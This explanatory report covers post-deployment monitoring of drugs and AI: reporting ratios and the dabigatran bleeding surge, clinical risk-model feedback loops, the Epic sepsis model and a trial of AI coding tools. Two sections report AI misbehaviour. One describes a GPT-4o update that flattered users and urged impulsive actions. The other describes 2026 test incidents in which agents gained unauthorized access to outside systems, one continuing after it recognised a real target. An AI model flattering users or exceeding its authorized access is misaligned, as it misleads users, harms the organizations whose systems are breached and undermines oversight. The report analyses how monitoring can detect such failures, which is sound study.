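Analysts then need a rule for which ratios deserve attention. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*, a study of skin reactions, counted a signal only if the ratio was at least 2, at least three reports described the event, and two statistical checks suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation. One check required a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The invented drug's statistic is 34, so it would easily qualify.

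This calculation doesn't use the number of people who took the drug, so it is easy to run on thousands of drugs at once but can't give a rate of harm.

The ratio also doesn't compare exposed people with unexposed people. Everyone in the table took some drug, and someone suspected that the drug had harmed them. The ratio therefore depends on what else people report. If another 100 patients reported headaches after taking the new drug, bleeding would fall from 20% of its reports to 10%, and the ratio would drop from 4 to 2, even though the same number of patients bled. A drug that doubled the risk of every illness might produce a ratio of 1 for all of them.

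The choice of comparison drug can reverse the result. *Interactions of warfarin with COVID-19 vaccine/drugs, monoclonal antibodies, and targeted anticancer agents* counted 53,709 FAERS reports from patients taking warfarin, an old, widely used blood thinner. Of these, 29,017 (54%) concerned bleeding. Compared with warfarin alone, the invented drug would have a ratio of 0.37 and look unusually safe.

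### The surge in dabigatran reports

In October 2010, the FDA approved dabigatran (sold as Pradaxa), a newer blood thinner, to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. All blood thinners can cause bleeding, so the agency expected some reports, but it received far more. In 2011 it got more safety reports about dabigatran than about any other drug, according to a blog post from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

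The surge was hard to reconcile with RE-LY, the main randomized trial before approval, which had found no significant difference in bleeding risk between dabigatran and warfarin. FDA officials first read the reports and found no new risk factors and little sign that doctors were misusing the drug, according to the trade magazine MM+M (2013).

The officials then turned to Mini-Sentinel, whose insurance records show how many people took each drug. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) compared new users of dabigatran and warfarin. Patients on dabigatran had 1.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days of treatment, and patients on warfarin had 3.5. These rates equal about 6 and 13 bleeds per 1,000 patients treated for a year. The officials concluded that the large number of reports was an example of "stimulated reporting", in which attention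 to a new drug makes people more likely to report its side effects.

Suppose 100,000 people take each of two blood thinners, one old and one new, and 3,000 in each group have a serious bleed. If doctors report 1% of the bleeds on the old drug and 10% of those on the new one, the regulator receives 30 reports about the old drug and 300 about the new one. The new drug appears ten times as dangerous, although the risks are identical.

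The proportional reporting ratio can correct for part of this. If publicity makes doctors report every side effect of the new drug more often, bleeding's share of the reports stays the same. But news stories and law firms' advertisements about bleeding mostly bring in reports of bleeding, which also raises the ratio.

Data from England show that the number of reports can be a poor guide to risk. *Prescribing trends of oral anticoagulants in England over the last decade* found that reports of serious or fatal events on dabigatran fell from 338 in 2013 to 52 in 2019, partly because the number of people taking it changed. In 2019 edoxaban, a newer blood thinner, had eight times as many reports per prescription as warfarin, yet a large randomized trial had found less major bleeding on edoxaban than on warfarin. Some of the gap might come from how pharmacies count prescriptions, since patients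 often take warfarin in tablets of several strengths. But a gap this large, in the opposite direction to the trial's result, is hard to explain without differences in reporting.

### What later dabigatran studies found

The FDA officials were probably right about why they had received so many reports, but their comparison was misleading in the other direction. They acknowledged that they had not checked detailed medical records or adjusted for confounding, and said the agency was already working on two studies that would adjust for it.

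Randomized trials had found the opposite, with more gastrointestinal bleeding on dabigatran. An NHS summary of *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel Program With Randomized Clinical Trials* gives a pooled risk ratio of 1.41. RE-LY had found more of these bleeds at the dose most American patients take, although overall bleeding was about equal. In 2014 the FDA published an adjusted study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients, which also found an increase.

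| Evidence | Gastrointestinal bleeding on dabigatran, relative to warfarin |
|---|---|
| Mini-Sentinel, without adjustment | 0.46 |
| Medicare records, adjusted | 1.28 |
| Randomized trials, pooled | 1.41 (1.28–1.55) |

Pink Sheet's *Pradaxa Increases GI Bleeding But Not Heart Attack Risk, Medicare Data Show* reported the FDA's suggestion that the Medicare and Mini-Sentinel results might differ because the patients were of different ages. Age may be part of the explanation, but the lack of adjustment in the Mini-Sentinel analysis is a more obvious one. If dabigatran multiplied the risk by 1.41 in the Mini-Sentinel patients, those who took it must have had about a third of the underlying risk of those on warfarin (0.46 ÷ 1.41 ≈ 0.33). Doctors may have kept their older and frailer patients on warfarin because it was the drug they knew.

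The reports were useful in prompting the FDA to investigate, but they suggested a large general danger, whereas the trials showed a moderate increase in one kind of bleeding. The problem with RotaShield was easier to detect from spontaneous reports because a blocked bowel is so unusual in infants that a few cases stood out. Bleeding is common on blood thinners, so one more report of it is little help in judging which drug is worse.

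### A flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI put more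 weight on the users' response and launched the update. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this decision the biggest mistake.

Users may well have preferred the new version, at least at first, so the A/B test may have measured their preference correctly. But preference was the wrong outcome to measure, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had made the same mistake during training, when it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This reward probably pushed the model towards agreeable responses, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-up ratings as evidence of quality. A training method and a test that use the same flawed measure tend to miss the same faults.

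OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users posted examples of the flattery online, and the company monitored feedback and its internal data for two days. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came three days after the rollout began, and the full reversal was complete after about five. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Neither account separates what the company learned from complaints from what it learned from its own data, so complaints may be only part of the reason it acted.

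Users complained quickly because the fault was visible within a single conversation. A user who described a bad business plan and received extravagant praise could see the problem and post a screenshot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and many of them remembered how it had answered a week earlier, so they could informally compare the old version with the new one. OpenAI could reproduce the behaviour by typing a similar message, so nobody had to establish how often it occurred.

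OpenAI might have caught the fault before launch with a better experiment, in which graders scored both versions' answers to the same prompts for flattery. After the reversal, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over behavioural concerns even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase for interested users. Volunteers may notice oddities quickly, but they are self-selected, and those who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain about it.

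The episode also provides little evidence about slow-acting failures. OpenAI mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance as possible concerns, but the update lasted less than a week, too short a time to measure such effects. If the company had made the model slightly more flattering in each of ten updates, the change might never have been obvious to users.

### Four incidents with AI agents

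AI agents carry out tasks by taking many actions on their own, such as searching the web and running code. Between April and July 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. All of these agents were being tested, not serving customers, so their developers had, or could obtain, records of the agents' actions. These were favourable conditions for monitoring.

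The Australian case concerned a public website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent reached non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the timeline from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

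In July, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while attempting a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had detected the intrusion itself and that an AI agent system had carried it out. OpenAI learned several days later that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

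The other two cases occurred in cybersecurity tests involving Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the company had told its models they had no internet access, although they did. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) describes similar incidents with Google's Gemini model and says Irregular attributed them to the same issue.

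| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Public disclosure | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 24, by the Australian government | OpenAI, while reviewing old records |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | About July 8–13 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face found the attack; OpenAI found that its agents were responsible |
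| Three organizations (Anthropic) | From April | July 23–24 | July 30 | Anthropic, while reviewing old records |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July | September 18, after a newspaper report | Irregular, which told Google |

None of these cases needed a comparison group, because a single event is enough to establish the cause. The log records which agent opened which file, and that agent clearly would not have opened it without being run.

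But the victim's records may not be enough on their own. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system had attacked it but had not publicly identified whose system it was. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and on July 20 the company found evidence that its agents had carried out the attack.

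### Where the time went

Most of the delay came before anyone looked for the incidents. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and the evidence was in its records for about three months before the company began its review on July 23. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents. OpenAI's agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board before and during the Hugging Face attack, and the company later admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

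Reading a small sample of records would not have solved the problem. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six that led to unauthorized access, or about one in 23,500. Reading a random 1% of those runs would have given its staff only a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have needed to read about 39%. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, according to Information Age. Developers therefore need software that screens every run for a few kinds of suspicious action, and people to check what it finds.

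They also cannot rely on those affected to notice. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations it had affected, and neither had detected the activity. The Australian government had not noticed the Medicare breach either, and its investigation will examine why. Hugging Face, however, did notice the activity that affected it.

The Medicare case had a second delay, between discovery and notification. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident, then another 29 to tell Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had been validating and investigating the facts. On September 10, OpenAI emailed a warning to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the responsible agency saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness in their website on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cyber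 security officials heard about it only after nine days. OpenAI could have stopped its agent in June if it had been watching, but only the Australian agency could repair the website, so the detection delay for the repair was almost three months.

Public disclosure also depended on the companies' choices. Google learned of its incidents in late July and told the affected companies, but the public heard about them only when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them in September. Google argued that it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said the model stopped on its own in all three cases. That is relevant to how serious the incidents were, but outsiders could not judge the claim without knowing that the incidents had happened.

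The timing of the disclosures resembles stimulated reporting. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and says the admission prompted it. Irregular notified the other developers within days of Anthropic's discovery. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show almost nothing before July 2026 and then a cluster, although several of the events happened in the spring. The cluster shows that companies started looking, but not whether agents had become more dangerous.

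Finding out which models are safer also requires a fair comparison. Anthropic's incidents involved three of its models. The oldest recognized that it had probably reached a real company's systems and continued, while the newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The models faced different tasks and different evidence that their targets were real. To find out whether newer models behave better, Anthropic would have to put several models in the same simulated situation many times, which would cost fairly little compared with a trial on people.

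### Adapting drug monitoring to AI

Several researchers want to monitor AI the way regulators monitor drugs, a practice called pharmacovigilance. In 2021 Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in healthcare. Balendran and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, apply five features of drug monitoring to medical AI, including evaluation after approval in a larger and more representative population. They also argue that regulators need to be able to recall or withdraw an AI device that proves harmful. They answer the objection that AI systems are too opaque for this by noting that doctors widely prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands.

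That answer is convincing, since the FDA did not need to know how RotaShield damaged the bowel before acting on the reports, but it leaves out a bigger difference, which is that AI models change after release. A dabigatran capsule from 2013 contained the same active ingredient as one from 2010, whereas OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. A report that named only "GPT-4o" would not show which version had caused the problem, so AI reports need to record the exact version and date.

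Existing AI incident databases still fall well short of FAERS. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs one of them. Its entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and is dated September 1. The events took place from April onwards, and Anthropic disclosed them on July 30. The summary gives the right months, but an analyst who sorted entries by date would place the incidents too late and could not measure the detection delay.

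Duplicate reports also make incidents hard to count. Analysts who use FAERS can remove repeated reports using identification numbers. The problem with Irregular's tests affected Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could reasonably count as one incident, as four, or as one for every organization that an agent entered. Unless a database has a rule for such cases, its totals will depend partly on how journalists divided up the story.

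An analyst could calculate a proportional reporting ratio for AI products, for example by dividing the share of one company's incidents that involve privacy by the same share for all other companies. But the ratio would be affected by incident databases' heavy reliance on news coverage, which a participant in NIST's workshops complained about. Publicity distorted how often people sent in reports about dabigatran, but a database built from news stories leaves out unpublicized events entirely. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that does neither.

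These databases also lack any measure of exposure. News coverage cannot supply one, but developers can, at least for their own tests. Anthropic published the number of runs it searched, the number of incidents it found, and the dates of its discovery and notifications. If other developers did the same, analysts could calculate and compare incident rates, provided the companies had searched for the same kinds of event with similar care.

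## Clinical risk models whose warnings change the outcome

The developers of AI agents could find out what their agents had done because the actions were recorded. Hospitals that use AI to predict which patients will get worse have a harder problem, because the events that matter most are the ones their staff prevented, and those leave no record.

### When treatment makes a good model look bad

Suppose a model flags 1,000 hospital patients, each with a 30% risk of serious deterioration without extra treatment, so 300 of them would deteriorate if untreated. Doctors treat all 1,000, the treatment halves the risk, and 150 deteriorate. The model predicted twice as many events as occurred, so it appears to overestimate risk, even though it was right about what would have happened without the treatment.

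This is performativity. Doctors acted on the prediction and so changed the outcome it was about.

If the developer tries to fix this by retraining the model on the new data, the next version will estimate these patients' risk at 15%. If the hospital flags only patients above 20%, doctors will then stop treating them.

| Version | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat these patients? | Events per 1,000 patients |
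|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | Yes | 150 |
| Retrained on the original's results | 15% | No | 300 |
| Retrained again on the latest results | 30% | Yes | 150 |

The same comparison can also hide problems. If the treatment did nothing, 300 patients would deteriorate and the model would look accurate, although it had helped nobody. If the patients became sicker and their untreated risk rose to 60%, the treatment would bring it back down to 30%. The monitoring team would see no sign that the model was underestimating their untreated risk by half.

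### Accuracy can improve while patients do worse

Comparing predicted with actual rates tests calibration. Hospitals also measure discrimination, how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

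*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that discrimination can be just as misleading. In its example, a cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of the side effects. It uses a model to select the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit more from it.

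Suppose a centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gives everyone radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow-growing group, but without it only 20 of the fast-growing group survive. The model predicted that the fast-growing group would do badly, so its AUC rises when they go untreated and do even worse.

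For comparison, the table also gives the deterioration model's AUC, assuming that the hospital has another 9,000 patients with a 5% risk whom the model does not flag.

| | Deterioration model | Radiotherapy model |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before doctors used the model | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| AUC while doctors used it | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Effect on patients | 150 fewer events | 30 more deaths within six months |

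A hospital that judged the models by their AUC would keep the harmful one and withdraw the useful one.

van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC means harm, for a simple case with one treatment and one yes-or-no patient characteristic. The answer depends on what doctors did before. If they treated nobody and now treat high-risk patients, a falling AUC is good news. If they treated everybody and now treat only high-risk patients, it is bad news. Most hospitals already treated some patients and not others, so they can't apply this rule directly. In the same simple case, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed no outcomes, which makes it useless for deciding whom to treat.

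### What to monitor instead

A hospital could solve the problem by withholding the extra treatment from a random tenth of the flagged patients. Of those 100 patients, about 30 would deteriorate, which would confirm the model's prediction. Comparing them with the other 900 would also show that the treatment works. But about 15 of those 30 would have been fine with the treatment. That might be acceptable if nobody knew whether the treatment worked, but not if there was already good evidence that it did.

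*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines the choice in a milder setting. Its case study is a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. The doctor can book a follow-up appointment within five days or send the patient home without one. If doctors book appointments for the patients at highest risk, the raw data make the model's warnings look less reliable than they are and its predictions of no return look more reliable than they are.

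The researchers compared three quantities that a hospital could monitor: how often the model's positive and negative predictions are right on average, how often they are right within named subgroups, and whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup. A prediction of 90% is too extreme if the true rate is 70%, and so is 5% if the true rate is 15%. The assumptions depend on who decides about the appointment.

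| Quantity | Doctors decide | Chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average reliability of predictions | No unmeasured confounding, and overlap | Overlap, which the hospital can guarantee |
| Reliability within subgroups | The same | The same |
| Over-extreme predictions | No unmeasured confounding | None |

When doctors decide whom to book, estimating the first two quantities also requires a preliminary phase in which the hospital uses the model but only studies how doctors make that choice. The analysts then use inverse-propensity weighting, as with the AI tutor's logs, but with estimated probabilities. Overlap is a particular difficulty because doctors are likely to follow a more accurate model more closely, which leaves fewer flagged patients without an appointment for comparison.

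Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden decline in the model's accuracy after 500 patients and measured how quickly each method raised an alarm. They ran 12 scenarios, varying which patients the decline affected and how large it was. As in vaccine surveillance, they set the alarm threshold to allow for repeated checks, with a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

Monitoring the raw data detected the decline fastest when it affected everybody, partly because the follow-up appointments had already made the model's warnings look unreliable. In some other scenarios, it was among the slowest methods. Of the methods that corrected for doctors' decisions, checking for over-extreme predictions was consistently the most likely to detect the decline.

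Randomization did not always speed up detection. It did when the decline affected predictions for patients with an appointment, because more patients got one. When the decline affected predictions for patients without an appointment, randomization slowed detection, because fewer patients went without. Randomized and observational data worked about equally well for detecting over-extreme predictions, so Feng and colleagues considered it reasonable to monitor these with observational data.

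That conclusion depends on the analysts seeing everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' outcomes, as they could in the simulation. A real doctor may book an appointment because a patient seems confused or lives alone, and the records may not mention either. All these methods also measure only whether the predictions are accurate. Feng and colleagues note that measuring the device's overall effect on patients would require a different kind of randomization.

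### Using one trial for later versions

To measure that effect, investigators can randomize hospitals to use the model or not. But developers update models often, and repeating the trial for every version would be slow and expensive. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out what a single trial can reveal about versions it did not include.

For each kind of patient, the analyst checks whether some group in the trial got the same output that the new version would give. If the new version would raise an alert, the analyst uses results from a tested version that also raised one. If it would not, the analyst can use the control group, where nobody got alerts.

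This requires three main assumptions:

- For the same output, a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes. Doctors who trust a model are more likely to act on its alerts, so two versions that flag the same patient can have different effects.
- When a model raises no alert, doctors behave as they would without a model.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum, such as 0% and 100% survival.

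The third assumption matters when the new version flags patients whom no tested version flagged. The trial has no data on how alerts affect these patients, so the analyst has to allow for anything from all of them dying to all of them surviving.

In a hypothetical trial, a model raises an alert when a patient's risk score is above 50. The developer later wants to lower the threshold to 30, and the new version is exactly as accurate as the old one.

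| Risk score | Share of patients | Survival with the old version | Alert from old version? | Alert from new version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50 | 20% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| 30 to 50 | 10% | 95% | No | Yes |
| Below 30 | 70% | 98% | No | No |

Overall survival with the old version was 94.1%. For the new version, the limits are

lowest: (0.2 × 80%) + (0.1 × 0%) + (0.7 × 98%) = 84.6%

highest: (0.2 × 80%) + (0.1 × 100%) + (0.7 × 98%) = 94.6%

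The new version could therefore save one patient in 200 or kill almost one in ten. The assumptions do not rule out the second possibility, although it is absurd. If the new version were more accurate than any in the trial, the upper limit on the share of patients saved would be higher, because the trial would not show how much the extra trust might help the patients whom both versions flag. Raising the threshold is easier to evaluate, because every output of the new version would already have appeared in the trial.

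Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models at once, chosen to flag different patients. Researchers can also use the results to check the first two assumptions. If two models flag the same patients and those patients do worse with the more accurate model, the first assumption is false. Passing the check does not prove the assumption true, especially for models that nobody has built yet.

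A test of the method used simulated data from 5,000 patients. The simulation set one new model to be correct for 62.5% of patients and another for 47.5%, yet survival was 48% with the first and 71% with the second. A developer who released the more accurate update would therefore have chosen the worse one. Half of the first model's alerts were for the sickest patients, whom doctors were already watching closely, so those alerts added little.

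In a follow-up, *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) argue that the first assumption probably fails outside a narrow range of settings. If doctors trust an accurate model more, they will also be more likely to follow it when it is wrong. The researchers instead assume that greater accuracy helps when a prediction is correct and does harm when it is not. They also assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.

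The researchers tested both methods on data from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before deciding on bail. The defendants and scores were real, but they simulated the judges' decisions and the defendants' later behavior. The simulated trial tested a system that flagged 28% of defendants. Outcomes were on a scale from 0 to 1.

| New system | Share of defendants flagged | Gap between limits, 2025 method | Gap between limits, 2026 method |
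|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores, lower threshold | 80% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| New scores, same threshold | 46% | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The new limits contained the true value both times, but a gap of 0.12 is 12 percentage points on an outcome such as survival, more than the effect of many useful treatments. Neither paper compares its limits with the result of a second real trial, which would be a more convincing test.

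The newer method also requires that the prediction does not affect the outcome it predicts. This is reasonable for a model that detects pneumonia on an X-ray, since its output doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. It is false for the deterioration model, which is meant to prevent the events it predicts. Hospitals with such a model can only use the wider limits or run another trial.

### What hospitals and regulators check now

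Most companies appear to have no plan for even simple monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some companies may have had plans they did not publish.

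The FDA also collects reports of harm from medical devices in its MAUDE database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the reports on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or wrong. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reports of adverse events, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. This lower rate is weak evidence of safety, because a patient who deteriorates after a model gave a low risk score may look like any other deteriorating patient.

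Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with formal statistical tests that compare data from before and after deployment. The first tests look for changes in the data. The patients may be different, the illness may have become more common, or a new treatment may have changed how symptoms relate to outcomes. If the data have changed, a second set of tests checks whether the model's accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed margin or below a fixed minimum. Further tests look for errors concentrated in certain kinds of patients, which an average can hide.

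For example, a hospital might tolerate a 3-percentage-point fall in a model's accuracy. It measures accuracy at 88% in 1,000 patients before deployment and 82% in another 1,000 a year later. The fall exceeds the margin by 3 points, or about 1.9 standard errors, which is enough to trigger an alarm at the usual 5% level. With 500 patients in each group, the excess would be only 1.3 standard errors, too few to trigger the alarm. Checking more patients can be slow and costly because someone has to establish each patient's true diagnosis. Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the most informative patients to check, or using substitutes such as billing codes, though these can be unreliable.

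These tests would be an improvement for a model that reads scans, because errors caused by a new scanner or a different mix of patients are real errors. The tests can detect a shift in performance, but they can't show whether the tool helps or harms patients, or whether doctors are losing skill by relying on it. A test for falling accuracy could raise an alarm about the deterioration model because the treatment worked. Dolin and colleagues leave causal analysis to future work, and say that hospitals should also track treatment patterns and patient outcomes.

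### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled independent studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65 (0.61–0.70). Earlier research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients at its standard settings, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

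One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some of the model's predictions may have followed the doctors' judgement.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to the company, 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the original. The first independent study of the new version at several health systems appeared in February 2026, about four years after its release. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, analysed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They set each system's alert threshold so the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

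| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false alarms. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital could not safely copy another hospital's threshold. The study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so the alerts would have caught only about 42% of all cases there.

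Performativity could have affected these figures in both directions. The new version sent live alerts during the study, while the original ran silently. Early treatment after an alert might have prevented sepsis and turned a correct prediction into an apparent false alarm. But the study's definition of sepsis required doctors to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, as well as signs of organ damage. An alert that prompted a doctor to do both could therefore have made its own prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels at all four systems, which suggests that neither effect was large, although they could have cancelled out.

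The improvement in prediction is probably real, since it was large and appeared at every site. The study did not address whether more patients survive because of the alerts. Because so many organizations still use the original version, Epic could randomize the order in which willing hospitals switch and compare deaths between those that have switched and those still waiting.

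## Trials that contradicted what people believed AI did

People who use AI at work cannot easily judge how much time it saves them, because they do each task only once and never learn how long it would have taken without AI. Danish workers' reports of the time they saved are uncertain for this reason, as are answers to any survey that asks for the same comparison.

In 2025, two randomized trials compared beliefs about AI with measured results, one with experienced programmers and the other with beginners in a biology laboratory. In both, AI helped less than forecasters had expected. But when researchers tried to repeat the programming trial with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and the new results were hard to trust.

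### Sixteen programmers and 246 tasks

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, ran the programming trial with AI tools from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

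Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

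Because METR randomized tasks rather than developers, each developer worked under both conditions, and differences in skill between developers could not distort the comparison. The developers also defined their tasks before they were randomly assigned, so AI could not improve the result merely by producing longer code or splitting one job into three.

| | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
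|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (+2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, yet they believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI, which none of them could observe directly.

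The 19% figure depends on an adjustment for task difficulty, as forecast by the developers. Without the adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average when AI was allowed, but by chance those tasks were slightly harder according to the forecasts. The 19% measures the effect of allowing AI, whether or not developers used it, much as an intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of assigning a drug. In the recordings that METR's staff labelled, developers used AI in about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed.

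### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complicated.
- The AI's output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
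- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

In the recordings, developers with access to AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output and doing nothing visible on screen.

Since the developers were free to ignore AI, access should have slowed them only if they misjudged when to use it or cared about something besides speed. Some did say that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may also feel faster, which would help explain why their estimates barely changed after months of experience.

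The slowdown might be due mainly to the participants' inexperience with the tools. Willison noted that their exposure to language models varied, and only 44% had used Cursor before. However, the slowdown was similar among developers who already knew Cursor, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This is weak evidence against inexperience as the main cause, because these checks divide sixteen people into even smaller groups.

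The developers also timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, which could have biased the results. But they expected AI to save time, so this bias would more probably have hidden a slowdown than created one. They may also have done more thorough work with AI, because they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. However, developers who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others.

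As with hormone therapy and heart disease, the trial gave better evidence against the expected benefit than for harm. The data are consistent with a true slowdown of 3%, but not with a time saving of 20%. The trial also tested only early-2025 tools, used by developers on mature projects they knew well. Becker and colleagues thought AI might already help a great deal with new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better systems might soon speed up developers like those in the trial. The trial measured speed but not what developers learned, which other trials have tested.

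### When people refuse to go without

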